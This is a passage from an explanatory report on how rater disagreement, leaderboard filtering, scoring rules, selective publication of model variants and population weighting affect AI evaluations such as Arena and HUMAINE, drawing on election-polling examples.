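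Item difficulty, a rater's stable tendencies and passing noise all affect whether a label is correct. For example, a sarcastic joke is difficult for everyone to label, one rater may always miss sarcasm, and another may misread the joke at the end of a long day. These effects add up to a score, which a logistic curve converts into the chance of a correct label. A score of 2 gives an 88% chance. If a difficult item lowers the score by one point, the chance falls to 73%, and if a careless rater lowers it by another, the chance falls to 50%. One label can't show which effect caused a mistake, so researchers need several raters per item, many items per rater and, ideally, repeated judgements.

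The extended version gives each rater a truth of their own:

rater's own truth = shared truth + rater's personal interpretation

A rater's personal interpretation and a stable tendency to make mistakes can produce the same label. For example, two raters might both mark a sarcastic insult as harmless, one because they noticed the sarcasm and don't mind it, and the other because they missed it, though they object to sarcasm. Asking both to review their labels would distinguish the two cases, because only the second rater would want to change their answer.

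Chew and colleagues tried this on a language task rather than on safety ratings. Four people had judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. In one analysis, the researchers counted a label as an error if it differed from the label with the most support. In another, they did so only if the person who had given the label later rejected it. The table shows how much the chance of error varied between items, raters and assessments, as standard deviations on the logistic scale.

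| Variation between | Error means departing from the shared label | Error means rejecting one's own label |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Raters | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Two assessments of the same label | 0.22 | – |

An item one standard deviation harder than average doubled the odds of an error by the shared standard, while a rater one standard deviation worse than average raised them by about a third. By the personal standard, item difficulty hardly mattered, but a rater that much worse than average had over three times the usual odds of an error. Ambiguous items had nine times higher odds of error than other items by the shared standard, but only about two-thirds of the odds by the personal one. People apparently stood by their own reading of an unclear sentence even when others read it differently. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers called an item ambiguous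 if the raters had accepted more than one label for it.

To test whether raters share a single truth or have their own, the researchers modelled the chance that one person would accept another's label. If there is a single truth, most of the variation should come from the items, since some are hard for everyone. If raters have their own truths, more should come from the people who gave the labels and from particular pairs who tend to accept or reject each other's reasoning. Of the variation among these sources, the person judging the label accounted for 49%, items for 40%, particular pairs for 10% and the person who gave the label for 1%.

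Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, though they call this evidence, not proof. The evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because the two sources that should dominate under individual truths add up to only 11%. The largest source, the rater, may just reflect that some people approve almost anything, and four raters are too few to estimate such differences precisely. The two "assessments" in the first table apply different scoring rules to the same label, so they don't measure how a rater's judgement varies from day to day. A safety panel could run a better test by using more raters and having them judge the same items again on another day.

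### Error to reduce or information to keep

A developer who treats disagreement as error assumes that each answer is either harmful or not, and that better methods will bring raters closer to the truth. The Spring Health result supports this view for behavior that a form can describe. Further support comes from raters' very different scores for the same dangerous request in two wordings, since they can hardly have been expressing a settled value. A developer also has to make a single decision about releasing a model, because it can't release the model only to people who consider it safe.

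Others want to preserve disagreement between raters. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists in their study and found three coherent approaches, which put safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural context first. If one psychiatrist rates an answer 1 and another rates it 5, the average of 3 suggests a mediocre answer, though neither considers it mediocre. Jafari and colleagues argue that adding raters would not resolve such differences. The sample is too small to show how common each approach is, but the study shows that training and shared instructions don't guarantee a common standard. Li and colleagues likewise argue that safety systems should model disagreement, because people's values affect what they consider harmful. Aroyo and colleagues share this aim but concede that they can't yet reliably separate sincere differences from rater mistakes.

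The two views lead to different remedies, as this table based on Chew and colleagues' recommendations shows.

| Source of disagreement | If there is one right label | If raters have their own truths |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | Clarify the guidelines and test unclear items first | Keep the range of readings |
| Stable differences between raters | Train raters and correct for their bias | Recruit varied raters and report groups separately |
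| Passing noise | Shorten sessions, vary the order of items and remove rushed answers | Do the same |

The meaning of a split vote depends on whether disagreement among raters is treated as error or as information. Suppose two of five raters call an answer unsafe. If the answer has one right label, the votes are evidence about the chance that it is harmful, and the developer can set a threshold by weighing the harm of passing an unsafe answer against the harm of failing a safe one. If the disagreement is information, the votes are a rough estimate that 40% of people find the answer harmful, and the developer has to decide how many people, and from which groups, must object before an answer fails.

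Even when disagreement among raters is treated as error, a simple majority rule can miss more harmful answers than a single rater would. If five raters each independently catch a harmful answer 80% of the time, the majority catches it 94% of the time. But if each rater catches it only 40% of the time, the majority catches it 32% of the time. The DICES conversations that only the experts called unsafe may include harms that most raters miss. To catch these, the developer needs to require fewer votes to label an answer unsafe or use raters who know what to look for.

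Giving every group a veto has problems too. Suppose 30 groups of five raters judge a harmless answer, and each rater has a 10% chance of marking it unsafe by mistake. The chance of a false majority in any given group is under 1%, but the chance of one in at least one of the 30 groups is 23%. A developer that rejects an answer whenever any group objects would therefore reject nearly a quarter of harmless answers, unless it had more raters in each group or asked new members of the objecting group to confirm the verdict.

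The choice can differ between types of harm within the same evaluation. A pharmacist can check whether an answer gives a dangerous dose, so disagreement about the dose is mostly error. A joke about an ethnic group can't be checked this way, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give that group's objections. Answers about suicide involve both kinds of judgement. Clinicians can agree on whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts, but the psychiatrists seem to have differed over how firmly it should direct the person towards help.

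## Processing and publication of votes and scores

Before ranking models, Arena removes votes on heavily repeated prompts, votes from people who may have found out which model was answering, and votes that look suspicious. It then decides how much a tie counts, fits the scores and publishes them for some of the models it has tested. Mistakes at any of these steps cause processing error, which would remain even if the right people had voted and had judged every answer well.

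### Which votes Arena discards

Since July 2025, Arena has used a program that counts how often each prompt appears and keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common ones. Arena reported that this deduplication removes about 10% of all votes, more than any other filter for which it has given a figure.

Repetition was already common before then. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Arena had sent to models from the AI company Cohere. Removing duplicates cut the number by 20% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025.

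Whether this filter makes a ranking more accurate depends on the estimand. If one person pastes in the same riddle hundreds of times, the extra votes provide little information about other AI users. But if thousands of people independently make the same request, the repetition reflects how people use AI. Suppose model A wins 40% of votes on very common requests and 60% on everything else, and the filter cuts the common requests from 12% of votes to 2%. A's overall share rises from 57.6% to 59.6%, which adds about 14 Elo points to its lead.

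A second filter protects the models' anonymity. An AI model flags conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking its name. Arena discards these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. Smaller filters remove image requests sent to text models by mistake and the rare battles in which both answers came from the same model.

In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, and reported that the rankings barely changed. This suggests that the earlier inconsistency did little harm. The comparison doesn't test the filters themselves, because Arena used them before and after the change. Publishing the ranking with and without each filter, as Arena does for style control, would show how much each filter changes the ranking.

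Arena also sometimes changes the period from which it counts votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, including those for code and search, from votes cast on or after July 1. The model had been on these leaderboards since mid-June. Arena gave no reason in its changelog.

### Bogus respondents in paid panels

People who are paid to answer questions have a reason to answer without reading them. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020), a Pew Research Center study, measured how often this happens by comparing more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Four were opt-in, meaning that people sign themselves up, and two were panels recruited from random samples of home addresses.

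A respondent counted as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers that didn't fit the question, or approved of everything. Asked what leaders in Washington should get done, for example, some people pasted in biographies of George Washington. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of the opt-in samples and 1% of the address-based samples.

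These respondents tended to give positive answers. Among them, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare, the health care law his party opposed. Removing them lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two points in each opt-in panel and by four points on the crowdsourcing platform. Standard checks caught few of them, as 84% passed an attention-check question and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

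Bogus respondents can distort estimates for small groups much more. People who tick boxes at random will say they belong to a rare group about half the time, and 30% of the bogus respondents called themselves Hispanic, compared with 10% of the whole sample. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* cites a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in which 20% of respondents under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the statement to a random sample, 3% of young Americans agreed.

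Safety panels that report results by group face the same danger. If 5% of 1,000 recruits are bogus, and half of those claim to belong to a group that makes up 2% of the public, the panel will have about 25 false members of that group and 19 real ones. When harms are rare, random "unsafe" labels can also outnumber correct ones. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and 7% of labels are random while the rest are correct, 4.4% of all labels will be "unsafe".

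### AI programs that answer surveys

Careless people leave traces, such as contradictory answers, but Westwood built an AI program that answers surveys coherently, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025) quotes the main result, a 99.8% success rate against quality checks that included logic puzzles and questions meant to expose machines. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

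Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific track each participant's identity, device and behavior across many studies, and Westwood's program did not face those checks. They also complain that nobody else can verify the result because Westwood withheld the code. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is sound. Westwood showed that such a program can pass as a person but did not measure how many survey answers already come from one.

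Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer was "not yet". Two of the study's authors worked for Prolific, though an outside specialist called the analysis rigorous. Fraud by humans may be the larger problem for now. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes online groups whose members share advice on getting into paid surveys, and people who buy and sell worker accounts.

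Real participants may also ask an AI model for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have done so for other reasons, so the rate of AI use was probably lower. If a rater on a safety panel asks a chatbot whether an answer is harmful and submits its judgement as their own, the label looks the same as one from a human.

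### Dishonest votes on a leaderboard

Arena doesn't pay its voters, which removes the usual motive for survey fraud. But a company's staff or fans may want its model to win. Dishonest votes for one model all raise that model's score, whereas random votes only pull the scores of all models closer together.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that about a thousand dishonest votes could alter Arena's ranking if the site had no defences. Huang and colleagues found that dropping two votes could change the top model. They also cite another study in which adding a few hundred votes was enough to change the top ranks. These findings do not show that anyone has manipulated the ranking.

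False votes change the scores of new models the most because these models have the fewest votes. Against equally strong opponents, 100 false wins add about 8 points to the score of a model with 4,000 votes, but less than one point if the model has 45,000. In late November 2026, the top model on the text leaderboard had 4,255 votes and a lead of seven points.

Arena's defences have included a test that separates people from bots, detection of malicious users and limits on votes from one network address. In September 2025 Arena added a filter for people with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", whose votes it considers arbitrary. It has not reported how many votes this removes. Such a filter could also exclude honest people with unusual tastes, which would make voters seem to agree more than they do. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens, because Arena removes suspicious votes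 before it releases data. Singh and colleagues cite this as one reason they could not study manipulation.

### How scoring rules change the result

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model when it fits its scores, so frequent ties shrink the gap between two models' scores. In the log of 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, Bakshi and colleagues found that 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties, compared with 44% between versions of the same model. At those rates, a lead of 70 Elo points based on decisive votes alone shrinks to 45 points between unrelated models and 39 between versions of the same model.

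The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one score per AI model fixes the odds for every pair. In November 2026 Bakshi and colleagues tested this assumption on the same log, which covers 129 AI models. They added a multiplier, k, to the usual formula:

log odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score)

A k of 1 means the votes fit the scores. If k is above 1, the better model wins more often than the scores imply. The researchers set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models, leaving out ties.

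| Models compared | k (95% interval) | Win rate for a 100-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 (reference) | 64% |
| Same company, different generations | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 66% |
| Same generation, different sizes | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 67% |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 69% |

The assumption therefore fails, especially for closely related models. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same tendency, with multipliers between 1.15 and 1.24. In those votes, similar wording in two models' answers predicted the effect better than similar meaning did. But the size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Counting them as half wins, as Arena does, reduces the multiplier for versions of the same model from 1.37 to 1.19.

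Correcting the scores changed them by only 2.2 Elo points on average, and by no more than eight for any model, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more to a company that wants to know whether a new version of its model beats the old one. The scores implied a 55% chance that yi-large-preview would beat the related model yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 battles that did not end in a tie. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between two models were enough to estimate such a win rate to within three percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 percentage points off, regardless of the number of votes.

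Arena's scores for AI agents depend even more on definitions. Until September 30, 2026, its steerability score measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. Suppose agent A makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and promptly fixes 18, while agent B makes two and fixes one. Under the old rule, A scores 90% and B scores 50%, although A needs ten times as many corrections. Arena now judges every turn it can, so an agent gets credit for being right the first time.

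Arena's published table gives each model a unique rank and shows the rank spread separately, so a reader who looks only at the rank sees an order even among tied models.

### Which models appear and how often

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared in April 2025, was then the most detailed outside audit of Arena. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles and studied 243 models from 42 companies and research groups. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the site. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

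Exposure differed greatly between providers. Between January and March 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. Since January 2024, OpenAI had received an estimated 20.4% of all battle data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models with public weights and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% it said *The Leaderboard Illusion* had claimed. The study's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest laboratories tended to have several of them.

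Arena's reweighting keeps extra battles from raising a model's score, but those battles still narrow the score's margin of error and give the model's developer more prompts from Arena's visitors. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to the model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data.

To measure how much this access helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

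| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but the MMLU score didn't rise. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model became better at Arena's prompts but not in general. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the 112% doesn't apply to its leaderboard. That objection to the figure is fair, but the experiment still makes it likely that access to the data helps, since many prompts recur. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. MMLU is also a weak test of whether the model improved in general, because a model can become much more helpful in conversation without doing better on a multiple-choice exam.

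Arena also decides when a model stops appearing in battles. It had officially retired 47 of the 243 models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing without any announcement. This happened to 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

A retired model keeps its old votes but gets no new ones, even if visitors later ask for different things. In one simulation, four models competed first mainly on one kind of task and then mainly on another. Retiring one of them halfway through changed the order of the whole group. The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows only that this can happen. Reweighting can't fully solve the problem, because the retired model has no votes on the new prompts.

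### Private tests and the best of 27

Singh and colleagues estimated how many unreleased models each company was testing under codenames by collecting random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The counts are approximate because models' answers about who made them are not always correct.

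Publishing only the best result raises a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's score is its true strength plus a random error, and the company publishes the score with the largest error. Measure the errors in standard errors, assume that they follow a normal curve, and let Φ(x) be the chance that one error is below x. The chance that all 27 are below x is then Φ(x)²⁷. For two standard errors, this is 0.9772²⁷, or 0.54, so there is a 46% chance that at least one variant scores two or more standard errors too high. Averaging over all possible values gives the expected size of the largest error:

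expected largest error = ∫ x × 27 × φ(x) × Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0 standard errors

Here φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x. The table converts the result into Elo points for models that win about half their battles, ignoring ties.

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
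| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

In its reply, LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives nearly the same figure if about a third of the votes are ties. Singh and colleagues reported much larger effects from a simulation, but gave two inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 points for 20. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. The smaller estimate is more convincing for variants of equal quality, though 11 points would still have covered the gap between first place and fourth or fifth in some recent rankings.

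The researchers also entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. With margins of error of about ±21 points on each score, identical models would differ by at least this much about one time in four, so LMArena was right that the gap was ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

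Political campaigns can do the same with polls. If a campaign in a tied race pays for five honest polls of 800 voters each and publishes only the most favorable one, that poll will on average show its candidate with about 52% of the vote. The published margin of error is correct for a single poll. Readers who knew there had been five could subtract the expected two points. Singh and colleagues similarly want companies to disclose how many variants they tested.

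Unlike a published poll, a leaderboard score can become more accurate as new votes arrive. If the winning variant has 3,000 votes from the test and gets another 9,000 after its release, the expected excess falls from 13 points to about three. If Arena counted only the new votes, the expected excess would disappear.

Real differences between variants remain after new votes are collected. Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of ten points, and each score has a standard error of 6.3 points. The top-scoring variant should then score about 24 points above the average, with about 17 points due to real strength and seven to luck. LMArena considers it good that its tests help companies find their best models. However, the 17 points measure appeal to Arena's voters. If those voters favor long or flattering answers more than other AI users do, a company with 27 attempts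 can find the variant that benefits most from this bias, and more votes from the same kind of people will confirm its lead.

### The Llama 4 version that users could not get

In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely explanation: the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one Meta had released.

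Readers took the score to describe a model that voters had not judged. This problem differs from choosing the luckiest of several scores, because the score may have been a fair estimate of how much voters liked the version they saw. More votes would have made that estimate more precise, but it still would not have described the model readers had in mind.

### Arena's rules today

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score published when its model first opens to the public on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must promise publicly to release it within two weeks. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has tested the model again.

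Arena has adopted less of what Singh and colleagues proposed on private testing and the choice of models.

| Proposal | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score and allow no retractions | Companies see private results first and may withdraw unreleased models, but nobody can stop a test of a public model |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Several variants allowed, limited only by the site's capacity |
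| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience |
| List all retired models | A public list of models retired from battles |

In its 2025 reply, the company promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Arena's current "preliminary" label applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested, but the policy doesn't specify how many votes a model needs before Arena removes the label. The label also doesn't show the number of variants.

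The version that voters judge may also differ from the released one in its system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers. As late as April 30, 2026, Arena let a company choose the system prompt used to test a public model. A company could therefore have tested the same underlying model with instructions that its customers' version lacked. The current policy no longer includes this permission, but it doesn't explicitly forbid the practice.

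## Weighting votes to match a population

Arena weights its votes to correct for how often each pair of models is compared, but not for who votes. Pollsters weight answers by who gave them. If too many young people respond, pollsters give each young person's answer less weight and each older person's more. A leaderboard's operators could do the same if they knew the ages of their voters and of AI users in general.

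### Post-stratification

Post-stratification reweights group results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. Suppose 1,000 people vote between models A and B, and most of the voters are under 35 while most AI users are older.

| Age | Votes | Share of votes | Share of AI users | Weight per vote | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 800 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 55% |
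| 35 and over | 200 | 20% | 60% | 3 | 40% |

If every vote counts equally, A wins 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 40% = 52%. Using the population's shares instead of the sample's, A wins 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 40% = 46%, so B leads. On the Elo scale, A goes from 14 points ahead to 28 points behind. Each vote's weight is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample.

The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 200 older voters. A standard approximation gives the size of the loss:

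effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500, so weighting reduces precision as much as discarding half the votes would. The margin of error grows from about ±3.1 points to ±4.4, which is worth accepting to remove a bias of six points. But if the two age groups had differed by less than about four points, the extra variance would have outweighed the bias removed, and the unweighted result would have been more accurate on average. With 100,000 votes, the break-even difference falls to 0.4 points, so weighting is more likely to improve accuracy on large leaderboards than on small ones.

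Weighting also assumes that the voters in each group resemble the rest of that group. Suppose the 200 older voters are mostly enthusiasts, and other older users are evenly split between the models. The true share for A is then 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 50% = 52%, so the unweighted result was correct and weighting made it wrong. Dividing people more finely, for example by both age and interest in AI, makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer voters in each group.

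### The Xbox poll of 2012

The Xbox election poll showed that most of Romney's surge after the first debate came from changes in who answered. It is also a famous example of weighting a very skewed sample. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people from the last 45 days of the campaign. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The unweighted answers pointed to a landslide for Romney.

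The researchers divided the electorate by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 groups, or cells. The sample averaged only about two people per cell, and many cells for older women must have been empty, so a simple average within each cell would have been useless.

They used multilevel regression instead. In simplified form, the model is:

log odds of supporting Obama = baseline + effects of state, education, sex, age, race, party, ideology and 2008 vote

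The estimate for older Democratic women in Ohio therefore draws on everyone in the sample who is older, a Democrat, a woman or from Ohio. The model also pulls the estimated effects of small groups towards the average. The result is similar to adding 20 evenly split respondents to every group. If all four respondents in a group support Obama, the group's estimate would fall from 100% to 58%. In a group of 400 with 70% support, it would fall only to 69%. This stops a few people from producing extreme estimates, but it introduces some bias for small groups that really are unusual.

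Post-stratification then weighted each cell by its share of the electorate. Wang and colleagues took the shares from a 2008 exit poll of 101,638 voters, because the Census Bureau's usual survey doesn't record party. On the day before the election, their estimate of Obama's support was within 0.6 percentage points of his actual share. The average error across the states and Washington, D.C., was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, the estimate of 49.5% was a point above the exit poll's figure.

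The poll's size helped offset the precision lost to such heavy weighting. If sex and being under 30 were unrelated, weighting for only those two traits would reduce the 345,858 people polled to an effective sample size of about 42,000. A poll of 1,000 people with the same skew would have an effective sample size of about 120.

Andrew Mercer of the Pew Research Center argues that multilevel regression with post-stratification worked in the Xbox study because the researchers knew each person's party and the distribution of parties among voters. His argument appears in an exchange that Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the study, published in *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis…*. Mercer thinks many researchers wrongly concluded from the study that the method can repair any sample. When Pew tested other weighting methods, complex methods did only slightly better than simple ones,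 and no better when they used only demographics.

Gelman agrees that the data matter most. He argues for the complex method because it can handle more variables, whereas simple weighting on many combinations of traits gives "hopelessly noisy weights". The Xbox answers support both of them, since most of the apparent fall in Obama's support after the debate disappeared only when the weights included party, ideology and past vote.

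### The polls of 2016

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, a professional body for survey researchers, has investigated the polls after each of the last three presidential elections. The table comes from its latest investigation, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). The table covers polls for all offices in the last two weeks of each campaign and shows the error in the margin between the two parties.

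| Year | Average error, in points | Average error in the Democrats' favor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 2020 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

National polls did well in 2016. They put Hillary Clinton ahead by 3.2 points on average, and she won the popular vote by 2.1. Polls in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania also showed her ahead, but Donald Trump won all three states and the presidency.

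*An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues) found that part of the polls' error came from not weighting by education. College graduates are more likely to answer polls, and in 2016 they were more likely to vote for Clinton. Only 18% of final polls in Michigan and 27% in Wisconsin adjusted for education, compared with 52% of national polls. If a pollster didn't disclose its weights, these figures count its polls as not adjusted for education.

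Leaving education out of the weighting had done little harm in 2012, when the most and least educated voters both favored Obama. Polls had too many people with postgraduate degrees, but these people voted much like the less educated voters the polls were missing. In 2016 the two groups voted very differently. The University of New Hampshire's final poll had Clinton 11 points ahead in a state she won by 0.4. Its director had left education out because it had made no difference before, and adding it afterwards produced a tie. A leaderboard could go wrong in the same way if two groups of users who had previously agreed disagreed about a new kind of model.

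The failure to weight by education explains only part of the polling error in 2016. Weighting by education would have cut Clinton's lead in a Michigan State University poll from 17 points to 10, but she lost the state. Most of those interviews took place before mid-October, and many voters decided late. In Wisconsin, about 13% of voters decided in the last week and favored Trump by nearly 30 points, which could have shifted the margin by about four points. Among opt-in online polls, those that weighted by education were no more accurate than those that didn't, though the comparison covered only five pollsters.

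Weighting can also make an estimate less accurate if its targets are wrong. In CNN's Florida poll, the unweighted result was almost exactly right. Weighting and a likely-voter model then raised the Black share of the sample from 10% to 14%. Black respondents favored Clinton by 92 points, so the adjustment moved the published result several points too far towards her.

### The polls of 2020 and 2024

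By 2020, most state pollsters had started weighting by education. Among 317 late state polls of the presidential race that disclosed their adjustments, 92% adjusted for education. In *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues found that national polls nevertheless had their largest error in 40 years, missing the margin by an average of 4.5 points. State polls missed it by an average of 5.1 points. Most of the error favored Joe Biden.

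The task force ruled out late decisions and the wrong demographic mix as main causes, and found no sign that respondents had hidden their support for Trump. A likely cause is that the Republicans who answered polls differed from those who didn't. Trump had called polls fake, which may have made his strongest supporters less willing to take part. Suppose half the electorate is Republican and 94% of Republicans vote for Trump, but only 90% of the Republicans who answer polls do. A poll with the right share of Republicans would still understate Trump's support by two points and his margin by four.

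Nobody can confirm this explanation without knowing how the nonresponders voted, and errors about new voters could have had a similar effect. But weighting by party or by 2016 vote did not fully correct the polls, which is what one would expect if responders and nonresponders differed within those groups. In terms of Meng's identity, weighting does not remove the correlation between answering and preference within a group.

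State polls of the 2024 presidential race were the most accurate since 1944, with an average error of 3.0 points, although polls overstated the Democrats' margin for the third presidential election in a row. Many pollsters used people's 2020 votes in their sampling, weights or turnout models. Past vote is a powerful predictor because most people voted for the same party again, but pollsters also have to measure it correctly and guess who will turn out. In most polls, pollsters assumed that the electorate would resemble that of 2020, and they missed a relative rise in turnout in counties that had backed Trump.

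Pasek and colleagues also found that pollsters who agreed on the overall result often disagreed about particular groups, especially Hispanic voters. The polls overstated Hispanic voters' support for the Democrats. Good weights can therefore produce an accurate total even when the results for some groups are inaccurate. A leaderboard that publishes separate rankings by age or country could likewise be accurate overall but wrong for some of those groups.

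The three elections show that weighting removes only the differences that the weighting variables capture. A leaderboard's closest equivalent to past vote may be the AI model a voter normally uses. To weight by it, a site would have to ask voters which model they use and find reliable figures for the public. The weighting would help only if a voter's usual model predicted their votes between unnamed models.

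### HUMAINE's demographic weights

HUMAINE, Prolific's study of paid participants, was designed for this kind of weighting. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They sampled 22 overlapping groups:

| Country | Age bands | Ethnic groups | Political groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, for example, belonged to three of these groups and could take part once for each. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Participants sent both models the same messages for at least three turns before judging them.

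The scoring model extends Bradley-Terry to allow for ties and for differences between groups:

A's advantage for a rater = (A's general strength − B's) + (A's adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics − B's) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment. The statistical model pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the votes support a larger one, much as the Xbox model did with small groups. It then averages the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population, and adds the result to the AI model's general strength. Because the adjustments are added together, the scores can't fully represent a taste found only among, say, young conservatives.

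Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The other models' ranks depended on who was judging, and age mattered most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since many models were nearly tied, but chance alone would not obviously produce larger differences by age than by the other traits.

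### How 1% can change a ranking

In its June 2026 report on a later run of HUMAINE, Prolific concluded that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but Prolific argues that demographics can still shift a group's average even though they are a poor guide to any individual's judgments.

A voter's group can explain little of the variance in votes and still affect a model's rank. Suppose two equally large groups choose model A in 55% and 45% of votes. With votes coded as 1 or 0, the total variance is 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is 1% of the total. Knowing a voter's group therefore barely helps predict the vote. Yet A leads by 35 Elo points in one group and trails by 35 in the other, which is enough to move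 it many places in a close ranking.

The 1% also doesn't describe which model people chose. Prolific's most specific figure is for how much participants wrote in optional comments, and a related analysis looked at whether their ratings of separate qualities agreed with their overall choice. Country clearly affected the rankings. DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher in the United States on average, and Claude Opus models ranked three to four places higher in Britain.

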